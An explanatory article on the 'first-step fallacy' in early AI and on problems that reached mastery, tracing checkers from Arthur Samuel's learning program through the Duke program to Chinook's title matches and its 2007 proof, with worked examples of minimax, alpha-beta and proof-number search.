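# Early AI problems whose first successes led to mastery

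## The argument against extrapolating from first successes, and what counts as mastery

Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s as an attempt to write computer programs for tasks that require intelligence in people, such as playing board games, proving theorems, reading print and translating between languages. Within a few years, researchers had programs that worked to some degree on most of these tasks. They then had to decide what they could infer from such a program about the rest of the task. Progress on some tasks stalled for decades. On others, machines now outplay every human, apply a procedure that covers every case, or do the work daily with little human help. Machines have reached one of these standards in checkers, chess, Go, character recognition and symbolic integration (finding a formula whose derivative is a given function), and partly in theorem proving.

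### The first-step fallacy

The warning against reading too much into a first program came out of machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) surveyed the field in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it in June 1952. By the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, and spending that year was about three million dollars. The field grew because of its early results. Programmers solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could make good sense of the rough English that their programs produced from Russian, German or French. Many programmers came to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the few that remained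 were very hard.

A team that has solved nine problems out of ten may have nearly all of the work left, rather than a tenth, if it took the easy problems first, as almost everyone does.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern outside translation. Work on game playing and problem solving had also succeeded early, on simple tasks or at low quality on complex ones, and then met diminishing returns. Dreyfus objected in particular to a definition of progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal, which came from Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology of the field. He replied that by this definition the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon.

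Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" and quotes Dreyfus, who defined it as the claim that researchers have from the start been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Calling something a first step already makes this mistake, because it assumes that a last step lies on the same path.

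Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus deny that a program's success on the easy part of a task is enough evidence that the same approach will handle the rest. That does not mean it will fail. Dreyfus expected further progress on tasks with exact rules and few enough possibilities for a machine to count through. Both men also held stronger views. Bar-Hillel thought he had an almost complete demonstration that nobody would ever achieve fully automatic, high-quality translation, and Dreyfus thought digital computers were close to their limit. These claims need separate arguments, and a reader can reject both while accepting everything the two men wrote about first steps.

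The optimists replied that nobody had ever shown an insurmountable obstacle to machine intelligence. Dreyfus answered by rewriting Feigenbaum and Feldman's paragraph as a fifteenth-century plea for the philosopher's stone, which nobody had shown to be impossible either. He was right that the lack of a known obstacle does not give anyone a way to reach the goal.

But an early failure, like an early success, is poor evidence of what later programs can do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry rebuttal, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as a sign that the problem had no solution. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had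 been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence, but a description of the programs of 1965 cannot help to show the limits of what programs can do.

### Six first successes

A first success is weaker evidence that a problem will be mastered if problems that later stall often have one too. The six problems below were chosen because they ended in mastery, so they cannot be used to estimate how often stalled problems had early successes. They can show what happened between the first working program and the last.

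| Problem | First success | What the program or machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | early 1950s | Read clean typed characters of a fixed design |
| Checkers | 1955 | Arthur Samuel's program played a fairly interesting game |
| Chess | 1956 | A program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a board of six squares by six |
| Theorem proving | 1956–57 | The Logic Theorist of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics |
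| Symbolic integration | 1961 | James Slagle's program solved integrals of the kind set in a first calculus course |
| Go | about 1968 | Albert Zobrist's program played whole games at a beginner's level |

"Success" here means that a program did a recognisable part of the job, though other people would set a different threshold. Dreyfus declined to count integration programs as clear successes until somebody had tested them against human professionals and, where possible, compared them with programs that used no heuristics (rules that usually help to find a solution but can mislead). His demand had some basis, because the logician Hao Wang had written a program without heuristics that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes.

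### Three outcomes called mastery

Papert also complained that Dreyfus treated "can computers play chess?" as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could play chess to some degree. Asking whether a problem has been mastered raises the same difficulty, because "mastery" can mean three different outcomes, and researchers can achieve one without the others.

One standard of mastery is performance above the best humans. People establish it through contests, such as the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) describes this standard as a compromise. Researchers had wanted perfect play, but they found that a challenging game has too many positions and accepted expert play as the ideal instead. A superhuman program can therefore still make mistakes that nobody is strong enough to exploit. Decades after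 Kasparov's defeat, no one has proved whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White or a draw.

A proof or procedure that covers every case is a different achievement, and it is not measured against human performance. In symbolic integration, it is a decision procedure, a method that always ends with a correct answer, even if the answer is that no formula of the required kind exists. For games, the corresponding term is "solved", which has three senses of increasing strength.

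A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved what result perfect play from the starting position gives, even if nobody knows how to play that way. Hex is the standard example. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. No game of Hex can end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player could then put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy, placing another arbitrary stone whenever the strategy called for the cell that stone already occupied. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win as well. Both players cannot win, so the first player must have the winning strategy. The proof holds for a board of any size, but it doesn't show where to move.

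Epstein defines a weakly solved game as one with an algorithm that always wins or draws for one player, whatever the opponent does. Checkers has been solved only in this sense. The algorithm need not cover positions that never arise when the player follows it. If perfect play leads to a draw, the algorithm only has to secure the draw, so it may draw against a beginner whom a good club player would beat.

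Strongly solving a game means knowing the result of perfect play from every possible position, including those reachable only through a series of blunders. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for this, but few much larger games are.

All this assumes that the method can be carried out. In principle, one algorithm can play both checkers and chess perfectly by generating every sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. But as Papert pointed out, no physical computer can run it for either game. If an algorithm that can't be run counted as mastery, every finite game would have been solved before anyone built a computer.

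The remaining outcome is routine use with a small share of cases left to people. It suits work such as reading mail, where there is no champion to beat and no theorem to prove. Bar-Hillel recommended it for translation, with a machine doing part of the work, a human editor finishing it, and the labour divided between them as cheaply as possible. His condition, which applies well beyond translation, was that the machine must be able to identify the cases it can't settle and pass them to a person. Some groups in his field were prepared to accept output that read smoothly and was right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because the reader could not tell which sentences belonged to the other 5%. He preferred a machine that offered the editor several renderings when in doubt and was reliable whenever it offered only one.

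To judge how a case bears on the first-step fallacy, we need to know both whether the problem reached one of these outcomes and, separately, whether the original method, the technique of the first successful program, got it there. Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy shows why both matter. He noted that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up the alchemists' methods and reached the level of the atomic nucleus. The alchemists were right that it could be done, but their early success with quicksilver was not a step toward doing it.

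The program that masters a problem often uses only part of the method that had the first success. Samuel's checkers program searched ahead through possible moves and learned from experience how to score positions. Chinook, the later program that Jonathan Schaeffer's team used to solve checkers, also searched ahead, but according to Epstein it did not learn.

### How a program looks ahead

The early checkers and chess programs shared a method that still underlies much of computer game playing. The program examines each of its legal moves, each of the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some fixed depth. These possibilities form a tree rooted at the current position. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. Depth is measured in ply, where one ply is one move by one player, so six ply means three moves by each side.

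Unless the game happens to end within that depth, the program needs a way to judge the positions at the bottom of the tree. An evaluation function supplies it, a formula that scores a position without playing it out. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measurable feature, such as the difference in material or in the number of available moves, and each w is the weight that the programmer or a learning procedure gives that feature. Suppose a lead of one pawn counts 1 and each extra legal move counts 0.1. A program that is a pawn ahead but has five fewer moves than its opponent then scores its position at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

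Minimax search uses these scores to choose a move, on the assumption that each side plays its best move. In a tree two ply deep, for example, the program might have three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent three replies to each. High scores are good for the program.

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 5 | 4 |
| B | 2, 9, 7 | 2 |
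| C | 8, 3, 1 | 1 |

B could lead to a 9, but the opponent will choose the reply that leaves 2. The opponent's best reply to each move is the minimum of its row, so the program finds each row's minimum and plays the move with the largest one, which is A with 4. In a deeper tree, the program repeats these two operations level by level, from the bottom up to the root.

The result of a search is only as reliable as the scores it uses. Epstein warns that a search may miss trouble just beyond the point where it stops. For example, a program that stops right after capturing a pawn with its queen will not see that it loses the queen on the next ply. Some programs therefore search further from attractive positions to check their scores.

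Alpha-beta search chooses the same move with less work. It goes through the same table from left to right and from top to bottom. After scoring the three replies to A, the program is guaranteed at least 4. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2, because the opponent can always choose that reply. The 9 and the 7 cannot matter, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 8, which does not rule C out. The second scores 3, which is below 4, so the program drops C without scoring the last reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine. The 4 that it kept for comparison is called alpha. In deeper trees the program also keeps a matching bound, beta, for what the opponent is already guaranteed.

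The saving depends on the order of the search. If the program had looked at C first, then B, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. If it had started with A and looked at the opponent's strongest reply first in each of the other rows, it would have had to score only five.

To prove that the chosen move is worth at least 4, the program must examine all the opponent's replies but only one move of its own at each turn. To prove that no other move is worth more, it must examine all its own moves but only one good reply to each. Each proof branches only at every second ply, and the two share one line. With branching factor b and an even depth d, the best-case count is therefore 2 × b^(d/2) − 1, which for the small tree gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

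In chess, with about 35 legal moves in a position, a full search to six ply has 35⁶ positions at the bottom, or about 1.8 billion. In the best case, alpha-beta scores only 85,749 of them, about twice the figure often given, which is the square root of the total, 35³. A machine that scores a thousand positions a second would need three weeks for the full search and a minute and a half for the best case of alpha-beta. By scoring as many positions as the full six-ply search, alpha-beta could at best search nearly twelve ply. No program reaches this limit, since ordering the moves perfectly would require knowing the best ones beforehand, but good guesses about which moves to try first achieve much of the gain.

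A cruder way to save work is to drop moves that look unpromising. Papert describes chess programs of the 1960s that searched to a depth of about six and followed only the moves that a separate routine judged plausible. Such a program can discard the best move. Dreyfus had argued that every known heuristic for chess either excluded some good moves or left the program exposed to exponential growth. Alpha-beta avoids the first problem because it excludes nothing that matters, but it only halves the exponent, so the growth is still exponential.

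The number of positions a program must score to search to a given depth depends on the branching factor. Papert put it at about 7 for checkers and 30 for chess, and Epstein gives 250 for Go. To search six ply with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta must score 685 positions in checkers, some 54,000 in chess on Papert's figure, and about 31 million in Go.

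## Checkers: Samuel's learning program and the belief that the game was solved

Arthur Samuel began designing a checkers program in 1947 at the University of Illinois, for a computer that existed only on paper. He joined IBM in 1949 and had a program running there early in 1952. In a letter about its origins, Samuel (1979) conceded that the British programmer Christopher Strachey had published on the subject first, and added that his own program did not play an interesting game until the IBM 704 arrived in 1954. He did claim to be the first to add learning. In 1955 he finished a version that learned, and he showed it on television in February 1956.

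In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel tested two ways for the program to improve with experience. In rote learning, it stored positions with their scores. In what he called generalization, it changed how it scored positions. He preferred checkers to chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

### How the program chose its moves and learned

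The program chose a move by minimax search, usually in about 30 seconds. It always looked at least three ply ahead. Where a capture or an exchange was pending, it searched deeper, up to 20 ply, so that it rarely had to score a position in the middle of an exchange.

The program's evaluation function was a weighted sum, which Samuel called a scoring polynomial. The main term was the advantage in pieces, with kings and ordinary men weighted 3 to 2. Other terms measured how many squares a side could move to, how well it controlled the centre, or whether it still held key squares on its back row. Samuel fixed the piece term himself and never let the program change it, because that term defined the program's goal. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have tried to give its pieces away and learned to do so more effectively.

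For rote learning, the program saved each position that came up in play, along with the score its search had produced. If it had scored a position by searching three ply, and that position turned up in a later game at the end of another three-ply search, the program used the saved score instead of calculating a new one. It was then in effect looking six ply ahead. It saved the score from this deeper search too, which could extend later searches in the same way.

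Several early attempts failed because the program had no basis for choosing moves that made progress toward a win. With two kings against one, for example, nearly every move keeps the win. Samuel remedied this by shrinking a score slightly each time the search passed it up a ply, so that a nearby win scored higher than a distant one.

By 1959 the program had a library of about 53,000 positions. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not" an expert. He estimated that improving the middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions. At more than three machine words each, they would fill over three million words, and he thought the 704 could usefully search about one million. Rote learning had worked well in openings and endings, where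 positions recur or outcomes are clear, but Samuel could see that more of it would not produce a master.

Generalization needed far less memory, but it raised a harder problem. To improve its weights, the program needed a way to detect wrong scores, and its only measure was the scoring polynomial those weights belonged to. Samuel used the search to get around this. A score that comes from looking several ply ahead is usually better than one computed directly from the current board, even if the same polynomial produced both, so the program could use the look-ahead score as the target for the immediate one.

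Samuel had the program play as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This was meant to free Alpha when no small change to its weights could improve its play but a large one might.

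A simplified update can be shown with two terms instead of Samuel's sixteen. Suppose Alpha and Beta are level on pieces, and Alpha has two more squares to move to than Beta (mobility +2) but is one behind in advancement (−1). The weights are 10 and 8, so the immediate score is 10 × 2 − 8 × 1 = 12. Alpha moves, Beta replies, and Alpha's search from the new position returns a score of 20. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is 20 − 12 = +8, so the earlier score was too low. Mobility had raised that score, in the same direction as delta, and advancement had lowered it.

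For each term, the program keeps a running average, C, that measures how often the sign of the term's contribution matches the sign of the gap. A match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1. Each new result changes C by (±1 − C)/N, where N is 16 for a term that has rarely been used.

| | Mobility | Advancement |
|---|---|---|
| C before | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weight before | 10 | 8 |
| This move | agrees (+1) | disagrees (−1) |
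| C after | 0.50 + 0.50/16 = 0.53 | 0.40 − 1.40/16 = 0.31 |
| Weight after | 10 | 5.9 |

The term with the largest C keeps the maximum weight of 10, and the other weight is set in proportion. With the new weights, the earlier position scores 20 − 5.9 = 14.1, which is closer to the 20 that the search found.

Samuel's own weights were powers of two, which spread them much further apart. After 42 games, a term with a C of 0.45 had a weight of 2¹⁸, and one with a C of 0.10 had a weight of 2⁴. A term changed sign when its C turned negative. A term that repeatedly ranked last moved to the bottom of a reserve list of 22, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

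In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a loophole in the method. A program trained only to make its early scores match its later ones could succeed by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed piece term prevented this.

Alpha began a first series of 28 games with arbitrarily chosen terms and equal weights, and at first it played extremely poorly. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, however. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, including five of the last seven. One cause was that a blunder by the opponent also produces a positive gap, which the program credited to its own terms. After Samuel corrected for this and made several other changes, Alpha won 18 games of a new series of 28, lost four and drew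 six.

The two methods had opposite strengths. Generalization produced a good middle game but weak openings, and after 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a particular corner of the board.

The best-known claim in Samuel's paper is that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The paper reports no games between Samuel and the program. Beating him would not have meant much by tournament standards, since he later described himself as "not a very good checker player". The claim mattered as a response to people who thought a program could do only what its author knew how to do, but it gave no indication of how the program would fare against masters.

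### Signature tables and recorded master games

Eight years later, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) opened with a list of the program's defects. One was the weighted sum, in which a feature such as a strong back row added the same amount whatever the rest of the position looked like.

Samuel's replacement was the signature table, which Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, had first proposed. In Griffith's version, each feature takes one of three values: +1 if the program's side is ahead in it, 0 if the sides are level and −1 if it is behind. Five such features can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and the table holds a separate value for each combination. Samuel's later versions fed the values from several small tables into further tables, and a final table supplied the score. He kept a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game.

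The program filled the tables by studying about 250,000 positions from recorded master games. If the master had five legal moves, the combination of features produced by the chosen move got four credits, and the combination produced by each of the four rejected moves got one debit. A table entry's value was the credits minus the debits, divided by their sum. A combination with four credits and two debits would be worth (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

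Samuel measured how well the program's scores agreed with the masters' choices by (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of alternative moves that the program rated below the master's move and H the number that it rated equal or higher. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, which means it rated 63% of the alternatives below the master's move. The signature tables reached 0.48, or 74%, after about 175,000 moves. On a sample of 895 moves, with almost no look-ahead, the tables rated the master's move above all others 38% of the time and rated exactly one alternative equal or higher 26% of the time. Samuel added the two figures and estimated that the program would make an acceptable move 64% of the time before any deeper search.

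The program also searched more efficiently than before. Forced captures bring the branching factor of checkers down to about 6. Alpha-beta search alone cut the effective branching factor to about 4, and careful move ordering cut it to 2.6, close to the theoretical best of about 2.4, the square root of 6.

These results measure agreement with masters, but Samuel wrote that the program still could not beat them, and that the Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, had recently beaten it twice. He also reported no progress on what he considered its most basic limitation, that people still had to supply the features and the program could only weigh or combine them. The checkers experts he consulted, some of them the best in the world, could not put what they knew into words that he could program.

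### The Nealey game

By then the program's reputation rested mostly on a single game. In 1961, while preparing their anthology, Feigenbaum and Feldman asked Samuel for an appendix on the best game his program had played. Samuel arranged a game against a strong opponent, choosing Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the program won.

Accounts disagree about the date. *Arthur Samuel*, a memorial article by John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, dates the challenge to 1961, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* gives the same year. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* puts the win in 1962, as does Schaeffer in a chapter of his book on Chinook, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The challenge may have been made in 1961 and the game played in 1962.

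Accounts of Nealey's strength differ. IBM's newsletter at the time called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, and the memorial article describes him as ranked fourth in the nation. According to Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, never played in the leading tournaments and owed his reputation to beating local players. IBM now calls him a self-described "checkers master".

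Schaeffer replayed the game with Chinook, which evaluated it as a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Only one other move would have held the draw. Nine moves later the program weakened its own back row. Samuel's published notes call this move a master stroke that made the win certain, but Schaeffer found that it gave Nealey a chance to get a king and draw. Nealey missed it and lost. Afterwards he wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending and that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

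Schaeffer calls Nealey's mistake elementary, but it is not easy for a program to detect. A programmer who writes the blog brainwagon gave the position to his own checkers program, which chose Nealey's losing move at a depth of 18 ply. He blamed his evaluation function, which gave no special credit for guarding the back row. The program also repeated the later blunder by Samuel's program. Chinook needed only 11 ply to find the win after Nealey's move, but it also had an endgame database, a table of exact results for all positions with few pieces left.

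Nealey played a six-game rematch by mail over more than five months, winning one game and drawing five. Samuel had an analyst pick out the program's six worst moves and replayed them with different numbers of terms in the polynomial. Going from 15 terms to 20 improved none of the moves, and cutting down to 10 improved two. Using more of the features he had was not going to make the program a master.

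The program then played Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two best players it ever faced, and did not win a game against either, though accounts of the matches differ. In 1966 IBM helped sponsor the world championship match between the two men, on the condition that both also play the program. Schaeffer reports that it played four games against each and lost all eight rather easily. Samuel describes a 1965 match in which Hellman won four games by mail and drew one hurried game across the board, and he does not mention Oldbury.

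### "Didn't Samuel solve that game?"

Even so, the belief that computers had mastered checkers persisted, and Schaeffer collected examples of it. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman forecast that the game would soon be decidable. By 1975 *Science News* was telling readers that computers could play checkers by looking ahead to the end of the game. *Horizon* magazine in 1978 and *Omni* in 1979 called computers unbeatable. A popular 1979 book on the brain described champions as foolhardy for challenging an improved version of Samuel's program.

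These writers claimed both that computers outplayed every human at checkers and that they had solved the game. Samuel's program had done neither. In 1959 he estimated that following every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and, even at three choices per nanosecond, take 10²¹ centuries. Chinook's developers at the University of Alberta did not announce a solution until April 2007.

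Bar-Hillel had warned against taking a first success on a problem as evidence that a full solution would follow. Many writers thought checkers had already been solved.

The belief hurt researchers, although the direct evidence for this is one conversation. In 1991 Canada's main science funding agency rejected Schaeffer's application for money to do AI research on checkers. When he asked a member of the agency why, the man began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved that game thirty years ago. The University of Alberta also blames the myth for more than 25 years in which researchers worked on chess and largely ignored checkers. That is harder to show, because checkers had other disadvantages. Tom Truscott, who had written a checkers program himself, gave two of them in a reply to Trissel (1985) in the online discussion *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?* Few people were willing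 to put in the effort that a champion program would need, and few thought of checkers as an intellectual game. In the same discussion, Truscott had to correct a participant who asserted that Samuel's program had been better than every human player, including the world champion.

### The Duke program

Truscott and Eric Jensen, with Bruce Wright, had written their program at Duke University in the 1970s. On 7 May 1977 it played two simultaneous games against Samuel's program, which was by then at Stanford, and people relayed the moves by telephone. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) reported that time ran out with Duke apparently winning both games, though one might still have been a draw. In a letter to Jensen three days after the match, Samuel (1977) acknowledged that the Duke program seemed better than his.

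The match was not a fair test of Samuel's program. He had designed it to take five minutes a move but cut this to about 22 seconds for the match. He could not get his latest version to work, so he used an older one, whose store of recommended moves contained errors. Some of the errors dated from about 1954, when IBM's key-punch operators had copied losing moves from checkers books along with the good ones.

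Samuel thought his program differed from Duke's mainly in that it learned from examples of good play, while the Duke team had built in as much human knowledge of checkers as they could. But Truscott recalled that the team knew only the rules and that their program's strength was its search.

Opinions of the Duke program varied widely. W. B. Grandjean wrote in the American Checker Federation's bulletin in August 1977 that several thousand average players could beat either machine. Martin Gardner reported in *Scientific American* in 1980 that Jensen and Truscott considered their program about the tenth strongest player in the world. The program won one game, drew two and lost two against Elbert Lowder, whom Truscott described as roughly the second-best human player of the time. Five games are too few to support a world ranking, but a program that thousands of average players could beat would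 be unlikely to score that well.

The same programmers put about ten times as much work into a chess program, Duchess, which never reached an expert's rating. Truscott concluded in 1985 that putting as much effort into checkers as had gone into any of the top five chess programs would produce a world champion. He also thought that solving checkers might take little more work, because the search tree grew by a factor of only about two with each ply.

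## Checkers: Chinook and the 2007 proof that perfect play is a draw

Truscott's 1985 forecast turned out half right. Jonathan Schaeffer began work on Chinook at the University of Alberta in 1989, and within five years the program held a world title. Solving the game took another 13 years. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer had already written one of the top chess programs, but IBM was about to put far more resources into Deep Blue, so he looked for another game. He "naively thought" he could solve checkers. When he learned how many positions it has, he set out to beat the world champion instead.

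### How Chinook played

Chinook used alpha-beta search but looked much further ahead than Samuel's program, whose basic search went three ply deep. At the tournament speed of 30 moves an hour, Chinook searched at least 19 ply on average and followed promising lines to 30 ply or more, as Schaeffer and Lake report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996).

Chinook's evaluation function was a weighted sum of 25 features, with separate weights for each of four phases of the game. The team set the weights by hand after long discussions with a checkers expert. They also tried to tune the weights automatically, with linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms, but hand tuning gave better results.

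A study of Chinook's worst misjudgements showed that about half came from one tactic, in which a player gives up one checker and then jumps two. Whether this works can depend on 28 of the 32 playable squares, so the team could not write reliable rules for it, and a search at every position would have taken too long. They reduced the possibilities to eight million patterns, ran the search once for each, and stored the answers in a one-megabyte table. Together with a few simpler fixes, the table removed about three quarters of the program's major errors.

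Chinook's opening library held 60,000 positions, most of them from published analysis. The team checked every one by computer and made hundreds of corrections. When a search reached a position in Chinook's endgame databases, the program used the exact result stored there instead of an estimated score. Players must capture whenever they can, so pieces leave the board quickly, and Chinook could often establish the result of a game within its first ten moves.

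That result was usually a draw, so many moves were equally good against a perfect opponent. Chinook therefore scored draws between +1/3 and −1/12 of a checker, depending on how hard it would be for the opponent to avoid losing. In April 1994 it won three games and drew nine against Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion. In each of the three wins, Chinook had reported a draw before Oldbury made a mistake.

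### The matches with Marion Tinsley

Marion Tinsley had dominated checkers since the 1950s. By various counts, he lost three to five games between 1950 and his first title match with Chinook. In 1990 Chinook finished second to him in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. But the American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title. Tinsley, who wanted the match, resigned his championship, and the federations then created a separate man-machine title.

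| Match | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonton, 1990 (exhibition) | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| London, 1992 | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| Boston, 1994 | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Boston, 1994 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Petal, Mississippi, 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Tinsley won the London match 20.5 to 18.5, with a win counting one point and a draw half a point. According to Schaeffer's lecture slides *One Jump Ahead*, Tinsley won game 5, but Chinook won games 8 and 14, putting him behind in a match for the first time since 1958. Chinook then forfeited game 18, in a drawn position, after technical trouble, and lost game 25 because of a mistake in its opening library. With time running out, the team set the program to take risks for a win, and it lost game 39.

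Chinook played Tinsley again in August 1994, with a faster computer, a much larger opening library and more of its endgame databases complete. The first six games were draws, although Tinsley struggled to save the second. Before the seventh he said he felt unwell and went to hospital for tests. The next morning he resigned the match and the title, and within a week doctors diagnosed him with cancer. He died in April 1995.

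So Chinook became champion by forfeit, and nobody can tell from six draws whether it was better than Tinsley. There is much stronger evidence that it was better than everyone else. It defended the title against Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, and by 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. Schaeffer and Lake called this solving checkers "practically". They distinguished it from solving the game "publicly", meaning that Samuel's win over Nealey had left the false impression that checkers was solved, and from solving it "provably", which nobody had done.

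### Working backward from the end

A proof needs far fewer positions than the game contains. For one side, it has to examine only one good move at each turn, as in the best case of alpha-beta search, which reduces the number of positions to roughly the square root of the total. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that about 10¹⁸ positions could arise in reasonable play, so a proof might need as few as 10⁹, but it was difficult to find out which ones.

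The team worked from both ends of the game. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson et al., 2004) describes the backward half, called retrograde analysis. The analysis starts with one-piece positions, which are wins for the side that has the piece, then continues to two pieces, three, and so on. For each number of pieces, the program handles the positions in groups and first marks every position in a group as unknown.

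A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program looks up the result in a database it has already finished. It also looks up the results of moves that advance either side's leading checker, which are available because of the order in which it computes the groups. Then it goes over the remaining positions repeatedly, marking a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. When a pass changes nothing, the program records the unmarked positions as draws, because neither player can force a win from them. Some groups needed more than 180 passes.

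By 2005 the team had exact results for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. In the 1990s they had stopped at eight pieces. Those results first took seven years to compute, but only a month when the team recomputed them in 2001. To save space, they stored only whether each position was a win, loss or draw, left out results that a program could quickly recompute from a capture, and compressed long runs of identical results. The databases took up 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte.

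### Working forward from the start

Even so, the databases covered only about one in 13 million of the possible positions. To connect the start of the game to them, the team used proof-number search, which the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis had developed for solving games. The method answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Black can win from a given position. Each position gets a proof number and a disproof number. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out "yes" to make the answer "yes", and the disproof number is the same count for "no".

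An unexamined position has a proof number and a disproof number of 1. When Black is to move, one good move is enough, so the proof number is the smallest proof number among the positions Black can move to, and the disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. When White is to move, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the minimum, because Black must have an answer to every White move.

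Suppose Black has two moves, A and B. White has three replies to A, and the program has examined none of them. White has two replies to B, and the program has already proved that one of them loses to Black.

| Position | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 |
| After B | 0 + 1 = 1 | min(∞, 1) = 1 |
| Start, Black to move | min(3, 1) = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

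The search goes to B, where one more success would prove the win. If White's remaining reply to B prevents the win, B's proof number becomes infinite and its disproof number 0. The starting position then has a proof number of 3 and a disproof number of 1, so the search turns to A, where a single good reply for White would disprove the win. The program always works where the fewest results are missing, however deep in the tree.

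Proof-number search did not suit checkers particularly well. It gains most when some positions offer many fewer moves than others, and in checkers the number of moves varies little, apart from forced captures. In early experiments, Schaeffer and Lake found that alpha-beta search usually solved positions much faster, although proof-number search was occasionally far faster. The final system used both methods.

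*Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, explains how the team joined the two halves. A manager program kept the proof tree on disk, used proof numbers to select several hundred positions at a time, and sent them to solver programs on other computers. A solver first ran Chinook on a position for an estimate. If that didn't settle the position, the solver tried for up to 100 seconds to prove the result with a version of proof-number search that needs less memory. The manager added the results to the tree and chose the next positions.

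The manager also used Chinook's estimates to postpone work. In the first opening that the team solved, it began by treating any position with an advantage above 125 points as a win, with a checker worth 100 points. Once it had a complete proof on that assumption, it raised the limit by five points and repaired the parts that no longer held, repeating this until no assumed wins remained. This last stage used most of the computing time because the losing side in a hopeless position can sacrifice checkers to delay reaching the databases, and the program had to follow every such line to its end.

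### The opening move 09-13

Checkers notation numbers the 32 playable squares, so 09-13 means that Black, who moves first, advances a piece from square 9 to square 13. If White answers with 22-17, one of seven possible replies, Black must capture with 13-22. The team proved that the resulting position is a draw, so White can guarantee at least a draw against 09-13.

One of White's other six replies might be better, so the proof had to cover them all. For each, the team needed only one answer that guarantees Black at least a draw.

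| White's reply | Black's answer in the proof | Result of that line | Value of White's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22-17 | 13-22 (forced) | Draw | Draw |
| 21-17 | 05-09 | Draw | Black at least draws |
| 22-18 | 10-15 | Draw | Black at least draws |
| 23-18 | 05-09 | Draw | Black at least draws |
| 23-19 | 11-16 | Draw | Black at least draws |
| 24-19 | 11-15 | Draw | Black at least draws |
| 24-20 | 11-15 | Draw | Black at least draws |

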